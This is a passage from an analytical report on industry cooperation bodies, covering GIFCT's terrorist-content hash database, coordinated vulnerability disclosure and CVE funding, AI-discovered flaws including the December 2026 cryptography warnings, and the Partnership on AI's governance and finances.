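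The database gained about 123,500 hashes in 2025, but the number of distinct items did not change. Either most of the new hashes came from altered copies of old material, or members removed about as many items as they added. One attack can account for many hashes. The Christchurch footage has 90,772 and the video of a killing in Udaipur, India, has 119,764, while an attack on a bank in Louisville, Kentucky, has three.

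Activations doubled from seven in 2024 to 14 in 2025, but the number that opened the database to new footage fell from four to two. Six of the 14 were Incident Advisories, so the revised framework probably explains part of the rise, although six activations had already taken place under the old rules by the end of August. The 2024 figure is uncertain because GIFCT's later list omits two of the seven activations, for events in Mumbai and Aleppo.

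GIFCT spends less than 7 per cent of its budget on the database and incident response, and most of the rest on support for members, research, events and administration. The figure for the database and incident response would not include what members pay their own moderators and engineers, who find the material and compute most of the hashes. A shared database can therefore have a small central budget if several large companies keep doing this work.

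GIFCT's finances were weakening until recently. According to Grantable's *Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism Inc*, which compiles US tax filings, spending exceeded revenue in every year from 2022 to 2024, and total assets fell from $6.1 million to $4.9 million. Most members could choose whether to pay, although GIFCT had introduced suggested contributions at the end of 2021, with a leadership tier above $750,000. If Meta, Microsoft and YouTube each paid at that level in 2024, they supplied more than 70 per cent of that year's contributions. GIFCT made dues compulsory in 2025, and contributions rose by 17 per cent. GIFCT doesn't say how much of the increase came from ordinary members, so its dependence on the three companies may not have changed much.

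GIFCT does not publish how many uploads matched a hash, how many of those its members removed, or how many removals they reversed on appeal. The nearest thing to a test of accuracy is feedback from members, who can record whether they agree with a hash's label and inclusion. The vast majority of those who did so agreed, but members have given feedback on only one hash in fifty, and GIFCT does not say how they chose which ones to check.

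### How X left

X ended its GIFCT membership in 2025 "to focus on its internal trust and safety efforts", according to GIFCT's 2025 report.

X had lost its founder's seat on the board by then or at about the same time. In April 2024 GIFCT's *Who We Are About* still named X as a founding company, which entitled it to a board seat. The Press Council of South Africa's *New Strategic Plan a 'roadmap' for Big Tech-governed counter terrorism Forum*, an undated reprint of GIFCT's August 2024 notice about the plan, also lists X on the board. By July 2025, when GIFCT published its report on 2024, the board consisted of Meta, Microsoft and YouTube. X therefore left the board between August 2024 and July 2025.

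GIFCT's polite explanation may be incomplete. New India Abroad's *Anti-terror tech group worried Musk's X membership threatens its credibility* relays the August 2024 *Sunday Times* report on members' unease about X's seat. By that account, the *Sunday Times* also said that Elon Musk had let banned extremists return, sold verification marks to anyone who paid and dismissed much of the moderation team. X was also in open conflict that month with another industry body, the advertising alliance GARM. But GIFCT has not reported a vote to remove X, so the public evidence suggests that X resigned, perhaps under pressure, rather than being removed as a punishment.

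The published rules gave ordinary members no clear way to act on their complaint. They could not vote a founder off the board, and under the 2024 bylaws they still can't. A new collaboration could avoid this by giving founders fixed-term seats and making them stand for election afterwards.

GIFCT continued without difficulty after X left. It gained members and money that year, kept adding hashes, and filled both elected seats for 2026. X's departure may have harmed the public more than it harmed GIFCT. X no longer appears among the companies connected to the database, so a video that members recognise can stay up on X unless X's own systems find it.

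### Critics from two sides

The best-known criticism is the legal scholar evelyn douek's 2020 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *The Rise of Content Cartels*. It uses the term for arrangements in which platforms work together to remove material or people without adequate oversight. When each company moderates alone, someone whose post is wrongly removed can try another site, and differences between sites help to reveal mistakes. A shared database can repeat one company's mistake on every site that uses it. The person who posted the material sees only that one site removed it, and has no obvious way to challenge the hash. Small companies are likely to adopt the judgements of large ones, and a joint body with an official-sounding name makes the result look more legitimate than it is. Douek accepted that some problems require companies to cooperate, but wanted that cooperation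 to be overseen.

GIFCT's main reply is that each member makes its own decision about every match. This is a good answer if people review the matches. A large company can afford reviewers, but a site with two moderators may trust the database without checking, and GIFCT publishes nothing that shows how often this happens. The labels add to the concern, because about three-quarters of the hashes with a behavioural label are there for glorifying terrorism, which takes more judgement to identify than footage of a murder does.

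An outside audit could settle much of this argument. If reviewers checked 1,000 items at random and found 30 that broke GIFCT's rules for inclusion, the whole database would contain about 12,000 such items, give or take 4,000. But GIFCT does not hold the images and videos, and nobody can turn a hash back into a picture. This protects users' privacy but makes errors harder to find. The companies that found the originals keep them, and each decides how long to wait before deleting them. A company may leave a hash in the database after deleting the original, and then nobody can check it. Founders of a new database could have a second company confirm each item while the original still exists.

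The charge of ideological bias was plainly correct at the start, since the UN list covered only Al-Qaida, ISIL and groups linked to them. After a review in 2021, GIFCT widened its taxonomy, the rules on what the database may include, to admit attackers' manifestos and branded propaganda. Endicott's *Microsoft, Facebook, and other tech giants work together to battle extremist groups* relayed a Reuters report that GIFCT would also draw on lists from the Five Eyes intelligence partnership and Tech Against Terrorism, a UN-backed initiative, adding several right-wing groups. GIFCT now says it follows no single government's list.

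The published data allow only a partial test of whether the balance has changed. The hashes from Christchurch, Buffalo and Halle, all far-right attacks, make up about 7 per cent of the database, but GIFCT does not break down the rest by ideology. Widening the rules also does not address douek's complaint, because a database that covers more kinds of speech gives the companies that share it more power over what people can post.

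Two of the outside reviews of GIFCT's work bear on these criticisms. In 2021 the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR) assessed GIFCT's effect on human rights, and GIFCT later adopted a human rights policy. BSR also recommended a broader board, but the first elected members did not take their seats until 2026. BSR later helped GIFCT train members and review applicants, so a different organisation should judge how well GIFCT has carried out BSR's advice.

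The second review, in 2024, examined how members use the database and how well it works. Researchers from START, an academic consortium on terrorism, led a working group of member companies and experts from six government and civil society organisations. GIFCT promised to carry out the group's recommendations during 2025. Members had already deleted some hashes they no longer needed, and GIFCT has since built a members' portal based partly on the group's findings. Its 2025 report doesn't list which recommendations on accuracy and transparency it has adopted. GIFCT had said it wanted to increase the share of hashes with feedback, but that share is still about 2 per cent.

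Other critics think that GIFCT does too little. In *Content Moderation Shortcomings Are Topic Of Tech-Led Counterterrorism Initiative* (2020), the Counter Extremism Project accused the industry of failing to set the clear standards it had promised for removing extremist content. The group had offered the companies a competing tool, but its complaint is accurate in that GIFCT leaves removal to each member. In *The terrorism database big platforms rely on* (2022), the newsletter newpublic argued that GIFCT may lack the power to challenge its members, because they pay for it and employees of the founders govern it, and that membership gives a company a convenient excuse.

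It would be hard to satisfy both sets of critics. A common removal standard with penalties would answer the Counter Extremism Project's complaint but make GIFCT much more like the cartel that douek described. Publishing each company's matches, removals and successful appeals would help with both complaints, because douek's readers could see where mistakes spread and the Counter Extremism Project could see which members ignore the database. Each company would still be free to decide what to remove. Companies would probably object because they don't want the public to compare them.

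### From files to accounts

Hashes also have limits that better oversight would not remove. In August 2026 GIFCT reported on research with the UK Home Office into file-sharing services, where terrorist material remains available despite hash matching. People often post a link on one site to a file stored on another, and the first site has no file to hash. Gilmour (2026), in *Investigators Community of Practice Outputs Support Member T&S Efforts*, adds that extremists may approach a victim on one platform and move the conversation to another, so neither company sees the whole pattern. GIFCT has drafted a new non-disclosure agreement that would let members share other kinds of signals, and plans to work on rules for sharing links.

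The Tech Coalition's Lantern programme, launched in November 2023, already does this for child protection. Participating companies share signals such as email addresses, usernames and words that abusers use, and each company that receives a signal investigates it under its own rules. During the pilot, the file-hosting service MEGA shared links that Meta used to find and remove more than 10,000 Facebook profiles and pages and Instagram accounts, according to the Tech Coalition. A hash database cannot find an adult who is grooming a child but has posted no known image.

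Errors also do more damage in a system like Lantern than in a hash database, because a bad signal can put a person under suspicion on several services at once rather than just block a file. That person may never learn why. The Global Network Initiative's *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* summarises a discussion in which participants wanted companies to check the human rights effects of such systems continuously rather than in occasional reviews. GIFCT should arrange this before members start sharing links, while it can still make error reporting a condition of access.

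## Making the disclosure of software flaws routine

Thousands of companies follow coordinated vulnerability disclosure, although, unlike GIFCT, it has no board, budget or list of members. The practice grew out of a long dispute between the researchers who find flaws in software and the companies that sell it.

### How the quarrel led to a deadline

When the Morris worm spread in November 1988, the people trying to stop it had no agreed place to share what they knew. DARPA then funded a team at Carnegie Mellon University, now the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), that gave them one. Researchers could report a flaw to CERT/CC, whose staff told the software's maker in confidence and usually waited until the maker had a fix before publishing a warning.

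This suited the companies better than the researchers. Without a time limit, a company could leave a flaw unfixed for months while its customers stayed exposed without knowing it. From 1993 many researchers published their findings in full on the Bugtraq mailing list, because they believed companies fixed only the flaws that embarrassed them. Companies replied that publication helped criminals. In 2001 Scott Culp, a security manager at Microsoft, called the practice "information anarchy".

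A researcher who found a flaw could publish it without warning, and the company could ignore a report or threaten to sue. The compromise was to report the flaw privately and give the company a fixed time before publication. CERT/CC announced in 2000 that it would publish flaws 45 days after receiving them, whether or not the company had a fix. Two years later, Steve Christey of MITRE and Chris Wysopal, a security researcher, proposed a common procedure to the body that sets technical standards for the internet. They withdrew it after members doubted that the body should regulate people's conduct. The practice therefore spread from company to company for more than a decade before anyone made it a formal standard.

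### From report to publication

A typical disclosure has five steps:

1. **Report.** The finder describes the flaw privately to the maker. If the maker doesn't answer, the finder can ask a coordinator such as CERT/CC to step in.
2. **Acknowledgement.** The maker confirms that it has the report, checks that the flaw is real and estimates when it will have a fix.
3. **Fix.** The maker writes a correction and tests that it doesn't break anything else.
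4. **Identifier.** An organisation with authority to do so gives the flaw a CVE number. Many large companies number the flaws in their own products.
5. **Publication.** The maker releases the fix with a public notice, and the finder may publish a separate account.

A case from 2014 shows how a deadline affects these steps. Google had just set up Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, including software made by Google's competitors. On 13 October the team reported a Windows flaw to Microsoft and said it would publish the details after 90 days. Microsoft confirmed the flaw and planned to release a fix in February. Google replied that its deadline was the same for every company and would expire on 11 January 2015. Microsoft then moved the fix up to 13 January, its regular monthly release day, and asked Google to wait two more days. Google published the details on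 11 January. Microsoft released the fix for the flaw, CVE-2015-0004, two days later and publicly complained that Google had put customers at risk.

The deadline made the fix arrive about four weeks sooner, but enforcing it strictly exposed Windows users for two days with little benefit to anyone. Google changed its rule the following month, adding up to 14 days for companies that had already scheduled a fix. Since 2021 it has also generally waited 30 days after a fix before publishing technical details, to give users time to install the fix.

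Ninety days can be far too short when several companies share a flaw. On 1 June 2017 Project Zero told Intel, AMD and Arm about flaws in their processors. These companies and the largest makers of operating systems and cloud services, many of them direct rivals, agreed to keep the flaws secret until 9 January 2018. Outsiders worked out what was coming, and the companies published six days early, on 3 January. The companies had also chosen whom to tell in advance. CERT/CC and many smaller companies that needed to protect their own customers learned of the flaws from the public announcement. The disclosure procedure was much less established for a large group of competitors than for one finder and one maker.

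### Why companies didn't go back

Deadlines made it useless for a company to withdraw by ignoring reports, because the finder would publish anyway. In the earlier four-company example, members can punish a defector only by ending their own cooperation, which also hurts them. By contrast, a finder who publishes after a 90-day deadline needs nobody's agreement and loses nothing. Ashish Arora and colleagues estimated in 2010 that publishing a flaw made the software's maker nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment. Google later reported that makers took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws Project Zero sent them in 2021, down from about 80 days in 2018. Project Zero mostly examines large companies' products, so smaller companies may well be slower.

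Payment gave researchers a reason to keep reporting privately. In 1995 Netscape offered the first well-known bug bounty, a reward for reporting a flaw, but few companies copied it initially. In 2009 three prominent researchers campaigned under the slogan "no more free bugs". Google began paying for reports of flaws in its websites in 2010, and Microsoft, which had long refused, started in 2013. Firms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd now run bounties for other companies. A bounty is a selective incentive in Olson's sense, since only those who report receive it. If a company stopped paying, researchers might sell their findings to brokers, who resell them to governments. However, some bounties pay only finders who promise not to publish, which removes the pressure of a publication deadline.

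Standards gave customers specific procedures for handling flaws that they could demand from companies. ISO/IEC 29147, from 2014, covers how a company receives reports of flaws and publishes notices about them, and ISO/IEC 30111, from 2013, covers how it investigates and fixes them. Both are voluntary, but a large buyer can write them into a contract, and a company that agrees can't drop the procedures without breaking that contract.

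Governments then made parts of the procedure compulsory. In September 2020 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ordered civilian federal agencies to publish within 180 days a policy for accepting reports, and to promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow it in good faith. Congress has considered extending this to federal contractors. In July 2025 a House committee attached disclosure legislation to the annual defence bill (Friedman, 2025, *House authorizers advance major defense policy bill with vulnerability disclosure, CMMC amendments*).

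The EU has gone furthest, through its Cyber Resilience Act, whose reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026. When a company learns that attackers are using a flaw in one of its products, it must warn the authorities within 24 hours, send a fuller notice within 72 hours and file a final report within 14 days of having a fix. From 11 December 2027, it must also have a coordinated disclosure policy. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It is too early to know how strictly authorities will enforce the reporting duties. Authorities may now learn of a flaw before the maker has fixed it, and security experts objected in 2023 that a government store of unfixed flaws would be a valuable target for spies.

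By this stage, a company that stopped accepting reports would lose money and customers and, in Europe, might be fined. The other companies could carry on unaffected, because the procedure has no common fund or central office that depends on any of them. The list of flaws that they all use is much more fragile.

### One list and one payer

In the 1990s two security products could give the same flaw different names, so a customer couldn't tell whether the products had found one flaw or two. MITRE launched CVE in 1999 to solve this, with 321 entries. More than 530 organisations can now assign CVE numbers, including software makers, research groups and national agencies. The Record's *Future of CVE Program in limbo*, from September 2025, reported that such organisations contributed about 90 per cent of entries voluntarily. The US government, through CISA, paid for the central website and about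 a dozen analysts.

On 15 April 2025 Yosry Barsoum, a vice-president of MITRE, warned the CVE board in a letter that the contract to run the CVE list of software flaws would expire the next day. The letter leaked. MITRE told KrebsOnSecurity (2025) that the existing list would stay online but that nobody would add new flaws to it. Security tools worldwide take their information from the list, so they would soon have fallen out of date. Several people close to the programme said that its budget had been in doubt until the last minute on earlier occasions.

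That night, CISA used an option in the contract to pay for another 11 months. On 16 April a group of board members also announced the CVE Foundation, a non-profit meant to take over the list. They had been preparing it for a year, according to Government Technology's *Cyber Program Gets Federal Funding Extension, New Home*, so they had seen the danger well before the letter. But the foundation's website contained only a press release, and it hadn't announced its source of funding, so it could hardly have taken over the next morning if CISA had let the contract end.

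Others prepared for a second crisis. The Stack reported that Luxembourg's computer incident response centre had launched a decentralised numbering scheme, and the security company VulnCheck reserved blocks of CVE numbers in case the system faltered. In May 2025 the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, opened the European Vulnerability Database, which a 2022 EU directive had required before the crisis. The database does not fully replace the CVE system because it relies on CVE numbers, as an ENISA official explained in Government Executive's *A crucial cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (2026).

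The argument then turned to who should lead the programme. In September 2025 CISA declared that it should, and rejected privatisation. CPO Magazine's *CISA Outlines Future Vision for CVE Program* reports that Nick Andersen, the official responsible, called the near-lapse a "workflow issue" with paperwork and warned that private owners would put shareholders before national security. Board members told The Record anonymously that CISA had never led the programme and was one contributor among 470. They had also asked to see CISA's $57.8 million contract with MITRE and received no answer.

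Both sides identified a real risk. Software companies have a reason to keep embarrassing flaws off a list they control, and a government agency can lose its budget for reasons unrelated to the list. The board members' figure of 470 contributors doesn't resolve the disagreement, because apart from the government, none of them was paying for the central service.

CISA and MITRE later renegotiated the contract. In January 2026, MITRE staff told the board that there was "no funding cliff in March", when the extension would have run out, but again refused a member's request to read the contract (CVE Board (2026)). In March, CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reported that CVE had apparently moved from money left over in CISA's budget to a protected line. One source, Pete Allor, a board member who helped found the CVE Foundation, had little reason to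 exaggerate CISA's reliability, so the report is fairly good evidence. But Allor was describing an understanding of the change rather than a document, and outsiders still don't know how much the contract is worth or when it ends.

Congress could offer firmer protection. In June 2026 two members of the House proposed writing CVE into law and letting its money carry over from one year to the next. The proposal would also create a 15-member board, and CISA's director would appoint the rotating members. In runZero (2026), Tod Beardsley, a current board member who used to work at CISA, welcomed a board with real authority but feared that formal US control might lead other countries to set up their own numbering systems. CISA officials liked legal recognition but worried about detailed rules. The proposal didn't get a vote in the House.

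Even this law would leave the US government as the main payer. As in Olson's privileged groups, the other members have little reason to contribute while one pays the whole bill. KrebsOnSecurity put the previous year's award at about $40 million. Split equally among 530 numbering organisations, that would be about $75,000 each, which Microsoft could easily afford and a volunteer project could not. Charging for each entry would be fairer to small projects but would give companies a reason to leave flaws off the list. A fee based on revenue would avoid both problems, although somebody would have to persuade companies to pay for what they now get free.

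Europe's growing role in the CVE programme spreads the work more than the funding. ENISA now supervises some of the European organisations that assign CVE numbers, and wants the same rank in the programme as CISA and MITRE. Equal rank would help if MITRE had to stop, but only if ENISA could also run the shared database. A separate European numbering system would protect Europe from decisions in Washington but bring back the confusion that CVE was created to end. CSO Online reported early discussions about amending the Cyber Resilience Act to refer to an ENISA identifier instead of a CVE number. European officials could reduce the risk of confusion by matching every new European identifier to a CVE number for as long as both systems exist.

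### When AI finds the flaws

CVE now has to handle far more flaws. The programme expected to list more than 45,000 in 2025. By mid-September 2026, it had published over 67,000 that year and was forecast to reach 96,000 by the end of December, according to O'Flaherty (2026) in *CISA’s CVE program shake-up*. AI tools that search for flaws are one of the main causes.

CVE has survived its funding crisis but could still become less useful as it grows, since more entries don't necessarily make users safer. In *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026), the software identification specialist Tom Alrich warned that a growing share of new entries lack a machine-readable name for the affected product. Without that name, a company's tools may fail to recognise that the company uses the product. Caitlin Condon of VulnCheck noted that the programme could already measure many signs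 of quality but doesn't publish them.

Deadlines also work less well when reports arrive in bulk. Suppose a small project can fix ten flaws a month, and an AI company reports 100 on the same day. After 90 days the project has fixed about 30, and publishing the other 70 would expose its users to attack. Waiting is also risky, because attackers with similar AI tools may find the same flaws. The AI company could send the most serious reports first, or include tested fixes. It could also agree with the project on a separate deadline for each group of flaws before it sends any.

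CVE has begun adapting its existing procedure to AI with a pilot that lets selected AI companies assign numbers to the flaws their models find. In August 2026 the board confirmed that the pilot follows existing rules, and planned a small group to consider duplicate findings, who should get credit, and which flaws each organisation may number (CVE Board (2026)). These questions are hard, but reporting can continue while an established body works on them.

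Existing procedures didn't cover who should get a powerful flaw-finding model first, so Project Glasswing had to create a new one. In April 2026 Anthropic held back its Claude Mythos Preview model from general release and gave it to selected organisations to help them secure their software. This began as an exceptional measure for one model. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that in October Anthropic merged it with another of its programmes to form three levels of access. Experts quoted in the article thought fixing flaws was still harder than finding them. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page links to a disclosure dashboard and to a service that looks for flaws in open-source software whose maintainers ask for it.

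Glasswing therefore became a standing procedure within about six months, but it belongs to Anthropic, which decides who gets access and could end it without asking the participants. The work that follows a discovery is more likely to last, because the finder can report a flaw in the usual way whichever model they used. Participants should check that they could continue with another company's model if Anthropic changed the terms.

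### Flaws in AI models themselves

The ordinary disclosure procedure works for flaws in the websites AI companies run and the software they sell, but it fits less well when someone finds a way to make a model ignore its safeguards. The developer may not be able to remove the weakness with a single update, and a change that blocks one version of the method may miss another. The same method may also work on competitors' models, so telling only one developer leaves the others exposed. People can also disagree about whether the model's behaviour is a flaw.

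In early reporting schemes for AI flaws, each company chose which flaws to accept and how much to pay. When OpenAI opened a bug bounty in April 2023, it paid for security flaws in its products but not for ways of getting a model to produce harmful answers. Later that year Google extended its bounty to some attacks on AI systems, and in 2024 Anthropic offered payments for methods that defeat a model's safeguards across many topics.

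In 2025 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a standard report form, legal protection for researchers, and a centre that would pass each report to every developer affected. Some of this already has a basis. The institute at Carnegie Mellon that houses CERT/CC set up a response team for AI security in 2023, and members of the Frontier Model Forum share some findings with each other. But a researcher who finds a flaw in five companies' models still can't count on a single report, tracking number and deadline covering them all. The standing disclosure schemes belong to individual companies and are much less closely linked than those for ordinary software.

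### The cryptography warnings of December 2026

In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics rather than in one company's product, so no single company could release a fix. The two companies told the US government, and the public learned of the findings in stages over one confusing week.

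On Monday 30 November, Anthropic published separate research on theoretical weaknesses in post-quantum cryptography, the newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. On Wednesday the US National Security Agency (NSA), citing private disclosures from AI companies, called for an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography. Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft as well as the two AI companies, supported the call. The same day, the NSA and two other government bodies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat" (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, *The world is not ending*, 2026). Anyone following the news could easily have concluded that the government was recommending the methods Anthropic had just found to be weak.

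*OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (Johnson, 2026) describes online speculation that widely used encryption had failed completely and that banks had only days or weeks. Cryptocurrency prices fell sharply. On Saturday 5 December, the two AI companies said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their undisclosed findings were unrelated to Monday's research, did not affect the US post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat to the public. They promised to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed, also confirmed that the discovery was valid and saw no immediate threat.

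Set against the five steps of disclosure, the response had large gaps:

| Step | Ordinary software | AI models | Cryptography, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | To the maker or a coordinator | To the developer, if it accepts that kind of flaw | To the US government |
| Acknowledgement | The maker confirms the flaw and estimates a date | Depends on the company | No public record |
| Fix | An update from the maker | New safeguards, often incomplete | Every user moves to other methods |
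| Identifier | A CVE number | Usually none | None published |
| Publication | After a fix or a deadline | No common deadline | A general warning, with no date for the details |

Some of the response relied on earlier preparation. The United States had published its first post-quantum standards in 2024, so the government could tell people what to do without revealing the weaknesses. The companies also consulted officials on what to disclose and when. But the public announcements were largely improvised. Caputo and colleagues described Saturday's statements as an effort to avoid repeating a "chaotic rollout", and the companies' joint statement mentions no agreed procedure for such findings.

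Anthropic had handled two earlier findings more simply. In July it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which described weaknesses in a proposed signature scheme and in a reduced version of a common encryption method. Neither affected systems in use, so nobody needed time to prepare. A 90-day deadline would have been reckless for the December findings, because they concern cryptography that people rely on now and that can take an organisation years to replace.

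Secrecy without an end date also removes the pressure that made software companies act, and it prevents outsiders from checking the companies' account. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that they had reported the weaknesses "promptly", but they are withholding the exact dates of discovery. The choice of recipient also matters, because the NSA both protects American systems and spies on foreign ones, so it could benefit from a weakness that other countries haven't yet heard about. The processor companies left the US government out in 2017 and the AI companies told it first in 2026, and neither group was following a published rule about who should get an early warning.

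AI companies could agree on such a rule before the next discovery. They could give each finding a public reference number that reveals nothing about the method, name the agencies in several countries that will receive it, and commit to a date for the next public update. Project Zero has tried something similar since July 2025. Within a week of reporting a flaw, it publishes the maker's name, the product and the deadline, but no technical details. For cryptography, even the name of the affected method might help an attacker, so the first notice would have to leave it out. With reference numbers alone, people could still have known that Monday's research and Wednesday's warning concerned different discoveries.

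## Setting a mandate and keeping members at the Partnership on AI

Vulnerability disclosure is one narrow task. For AI, some of the same companies have also tried a broad forum that admits many kinds of organisation and can take up almost any question about the technology's effects. Founders have to choose between a broad and a narrow mandate early, because the choice affects who will want to join and what the members can later agree on.

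Breadth has advantages. Campaigners, academics and workers notice harms that companies miss, and the public has more reason to trust guidance that companies didn't write alone. A broad forum can also move to a new subject when interest in the first one fades.

The main disadvantage of a larger membership is that agreement gets harder. Suppose each member has a 90 per cent chance of accepting a given rule, independently of the others. Four companies would all accept it about two times in three, but 20 organisations would do so only about one time in eight. A forum can avoid this by letting its staff write the guidance, but members may then ignore rules they never agreed to.

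The Partnership on AI is the longest test of the broad approach among AI companies.

### Who governs and who pays

On 28 September 2016, researchers from Amazon, DeepMind and Google, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft presented the Partnership in New York (DeepMind, 2016). The new non-profit was to "advance public understanding" of AI and formulate best practices (Parloff, 2016, *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft*). Apple soon joined as a sixth founder. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, the first co-chair, promised to balance the board with people from outside the companies (Xconomy, *Tech Giants’ Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI*). Six directors from non-profits joined the board in 2017 (Partnership on AI, *Frequently Asked Questions*).

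The bylaws still require equal numbers of directors from companies and non-profits. Under the rules in Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance*, the board approves the overall strategy and every new member, but doesn't decide what individual projects conclude. Member companies make a yearly contribution towards general running costs. They can't tie this money to a particular project, although foundations can do so with theirs.

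Joining the Partnership commits a company to very little. The Verge's *Partnership on ai pai welcomes first china baidu member* (2018) noted that members make no legally binding promises but must "believe in and endeavor to uphold" eight principles. One is to try to ensure that AI benefits as many people as possible, a goal almost any company would endorse.

Whether companies held a majority on the board depends on whether OpenAI counts as one. Partnership on AI's *2023 Annual Report* (2024) names 14 directors, seven of them from large technology companies. Another was from OpenAI, which had a non-profit parent and which the Partnership listed among its civil society partners. If OpenAI counts as a company, companies held eight of the 14 seats. Partnership on AI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2026), which covers 2024, describes 17 of 19 directors as independent. On that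 form, the word means roughly that a director has no significant pay from the organisation or business with it, so an executive at Amazon or Microsoft can qualify.

The founders started the Partnership with grants covering several years. The tax filings in ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society* show what happened to the money (in millions of dollars):

| Year | Revenue | Spending | Salaries | Net assets at year end |
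|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 7.5 | 0.8 | – | 6.6 |
| 2018 | 10.2 | 3.0 | 0.9 | 13.9 |
| 2019 | 6.1 | 7.2 | 4.0 | 12.8 |
| 2020 | 7.7 | 8.5 | 5.1 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 6.0 | 8.5 | 4.5 | 9.6 |
| 2022 | 6.6 | 8.0 | 4.5 | 8.1 |
| 2023 | 6.5 | 8.0 | 4.7 | 6.6 |
| 2024 | 9.0 | 8.4 | 5.3 | 7.2 |

The Partnership ran a deficit every year from 2019 to 2023 and used up $7.3 million, more than half of its net assets. These deficits overstate the problem, because US charities usually record a multi-year grant as income when the donor promises it, so in some of those years the Partnership was spending money it had counted earlier. But by 2023 new money still wasn't covering costs, and at that year's rate of loss the remaining assets would have lasted a little over four years. Without the large early grants, the Partnership might have had to shrink sharply or close.

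Contributions to the Partnership rose by 43 per cent in 2024, and it ran a surplus of about $650,000. One good year isn't strong evidence of a recovery, since the contributions may include grants meant for later years. The surplus would have been about $130,000 without $523,000 in rent, presumably from subletting office space.

The Partnership employed 28 people during 2024. Its salary bill was only 4 per cent higher than in 2020, well below inflation, so its staff had probably shrunk. But the share of its spending that went to programmes rose from 63 per cent in 2020, according to Partnership on AI's *2020 Return for PARTAI Open to Public Inspection* (2023), to 76 per cent in 2024.

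The companies' share of the funding seems to have fallen steeply. Partnership on AI's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) gives it as 80 per cent for 2024, with 14 per cent from philanthropy and 6 per cent from other sources. Its *PAI annual report 2025* (2026) gives the 2025 split as 53 per cent from companies and 47 per cent from philanthropy. The 2024 figures may have been copied by mistake, because the same three percentages appear in the chart of that year's spending. On the tax return, income other than contributions is about 7 per cent of the total, close to the report's 6 per cent, but the return doesn't separate companies from foundations. The 2025 report gives no total, so the companies' share may have fallen because they paid less or simply because foundations paid more.

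The tax return also gives a rough measure of dependence on large donors, as it does for many US charities. It adds up five years of contributions, then subtracts whatever each private donor gave above 2 per cent of total support. For the Partnership, that threshold was about $700,000 over the five years to 2024, and donations above it came to $15 million of the $33.3 million in contributions. Large donors therefore supplied more than 45 per cent of the contributions, because the $15 million excludes the first $700,000 from each of them. If there were ten such donors, they gave about two-thirds of the money.

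Membership growth has little to do with this income. The Partnership had 98 partners at the end of 2020 and 119 in 2023, but the number of companies among them rose only from 17 to 19. Most of the newcomers were organisations that do not have to pay.

### Why Baidu and Access Now left

Baidu, the Chinese search company, joined in October 2018. Terah Lyons, then the executive director, called this "an important step toward building a truly global partnership" (CNN, 2018). Baidu left less than two years later, reportedly citing the cost of membership and recent financial pressures (Knight, *Baidu Breaks Off an AI Alliance Amid Strained US-China Ties*).

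The membership fee is a weak explanation for Baidu's departure. *Baidu Leaves Partnership on AI* cites Wired's estimate that companies paid a few hundred thousand dollars. A fee of $300,000 would have been about 0.002 per cent of Baidu's 2019 revenue of $15.4 billion. A company under pressure may still cut small items that bring it no visible benefit, but outside experts thought the tension between the United States and China mattered more. Baidu told the press that it was discussing renewal (IndiaAI), yet it isn't on the Partnership's partner lists for 2023, 2024 or 2025. A forum that wants members from rival countries should expect politics to interrupt their membership, and could offer a suspended status that lets a company return without a new application.

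Access Now, an international digital rights group, resigned in October 2020 after about a year. In its letter, it complained of "an increasingly smaller role for civil society" and said it had not found that the Partnership changed member companies' attitudes or got them to consult civil society systematically. It also wanted a ban on facial recognition and other biometric technology that enables mass surveillance, but had concluded that the Partnership would never support one.

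The disagreement over a ban arose partly because the group and the forum were poorly matched. VentureBeat noted that the members included the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which had led or supported bans, as well as Amazon and Microsoft, which sold the technology. No joint position could have satisfied both sides, and the Partnership published an educational guide instead.

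Lyons replied that the Partnership decides case by case where it can have the most effect, and isn't always in the best position to take a stance. It had taken clear stances on other issues. In April 2020 it opposed using PATTERN, a tool for predicting whether prisoners will be arrested again, to decide whom to move out of federal prisons during the pandemic. The obvious difference is that PATTERN belonged to the government, whereas facial recognition was a product of two founding companies, Amazon and Microsoft. Two cases are too few to show that the Partnership favoured its members, though they are consistent with that. Both companies did pause sales of facial recognition to US police in June 2020, during mass protests.

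On company behaviour, Lyons answered that changing an industry takes a long time and that the Partnership had been running programmes for only two years. She mentioned that Facebook and Microsoft were taking part in a contest to detect deepfakes. She also said that some companies had changed how they dealt with fairness, but declined to name them. Joining a contest doesn't change how a company treats its users, so this reply left Access Now's main complaint unanswered.

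Other members left with less publicity. Amnesty International, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Human Rights Watch were members in 2020 but are not on the 2023 list or the later ones. Samsung, McKinsey and the AI company Inflection are on the 2023 list but not on the next two. The lists don't include reasons for leaving, and some of these organisations may have left because of money or staff time. Still, losing three prominent human rights groups as well as Access Now matters disproportionately to this forum, because the presence of critics distinguishes it from a trade association. The ACLU, Article 19 and WITNESS have stayed.

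### What became of three products

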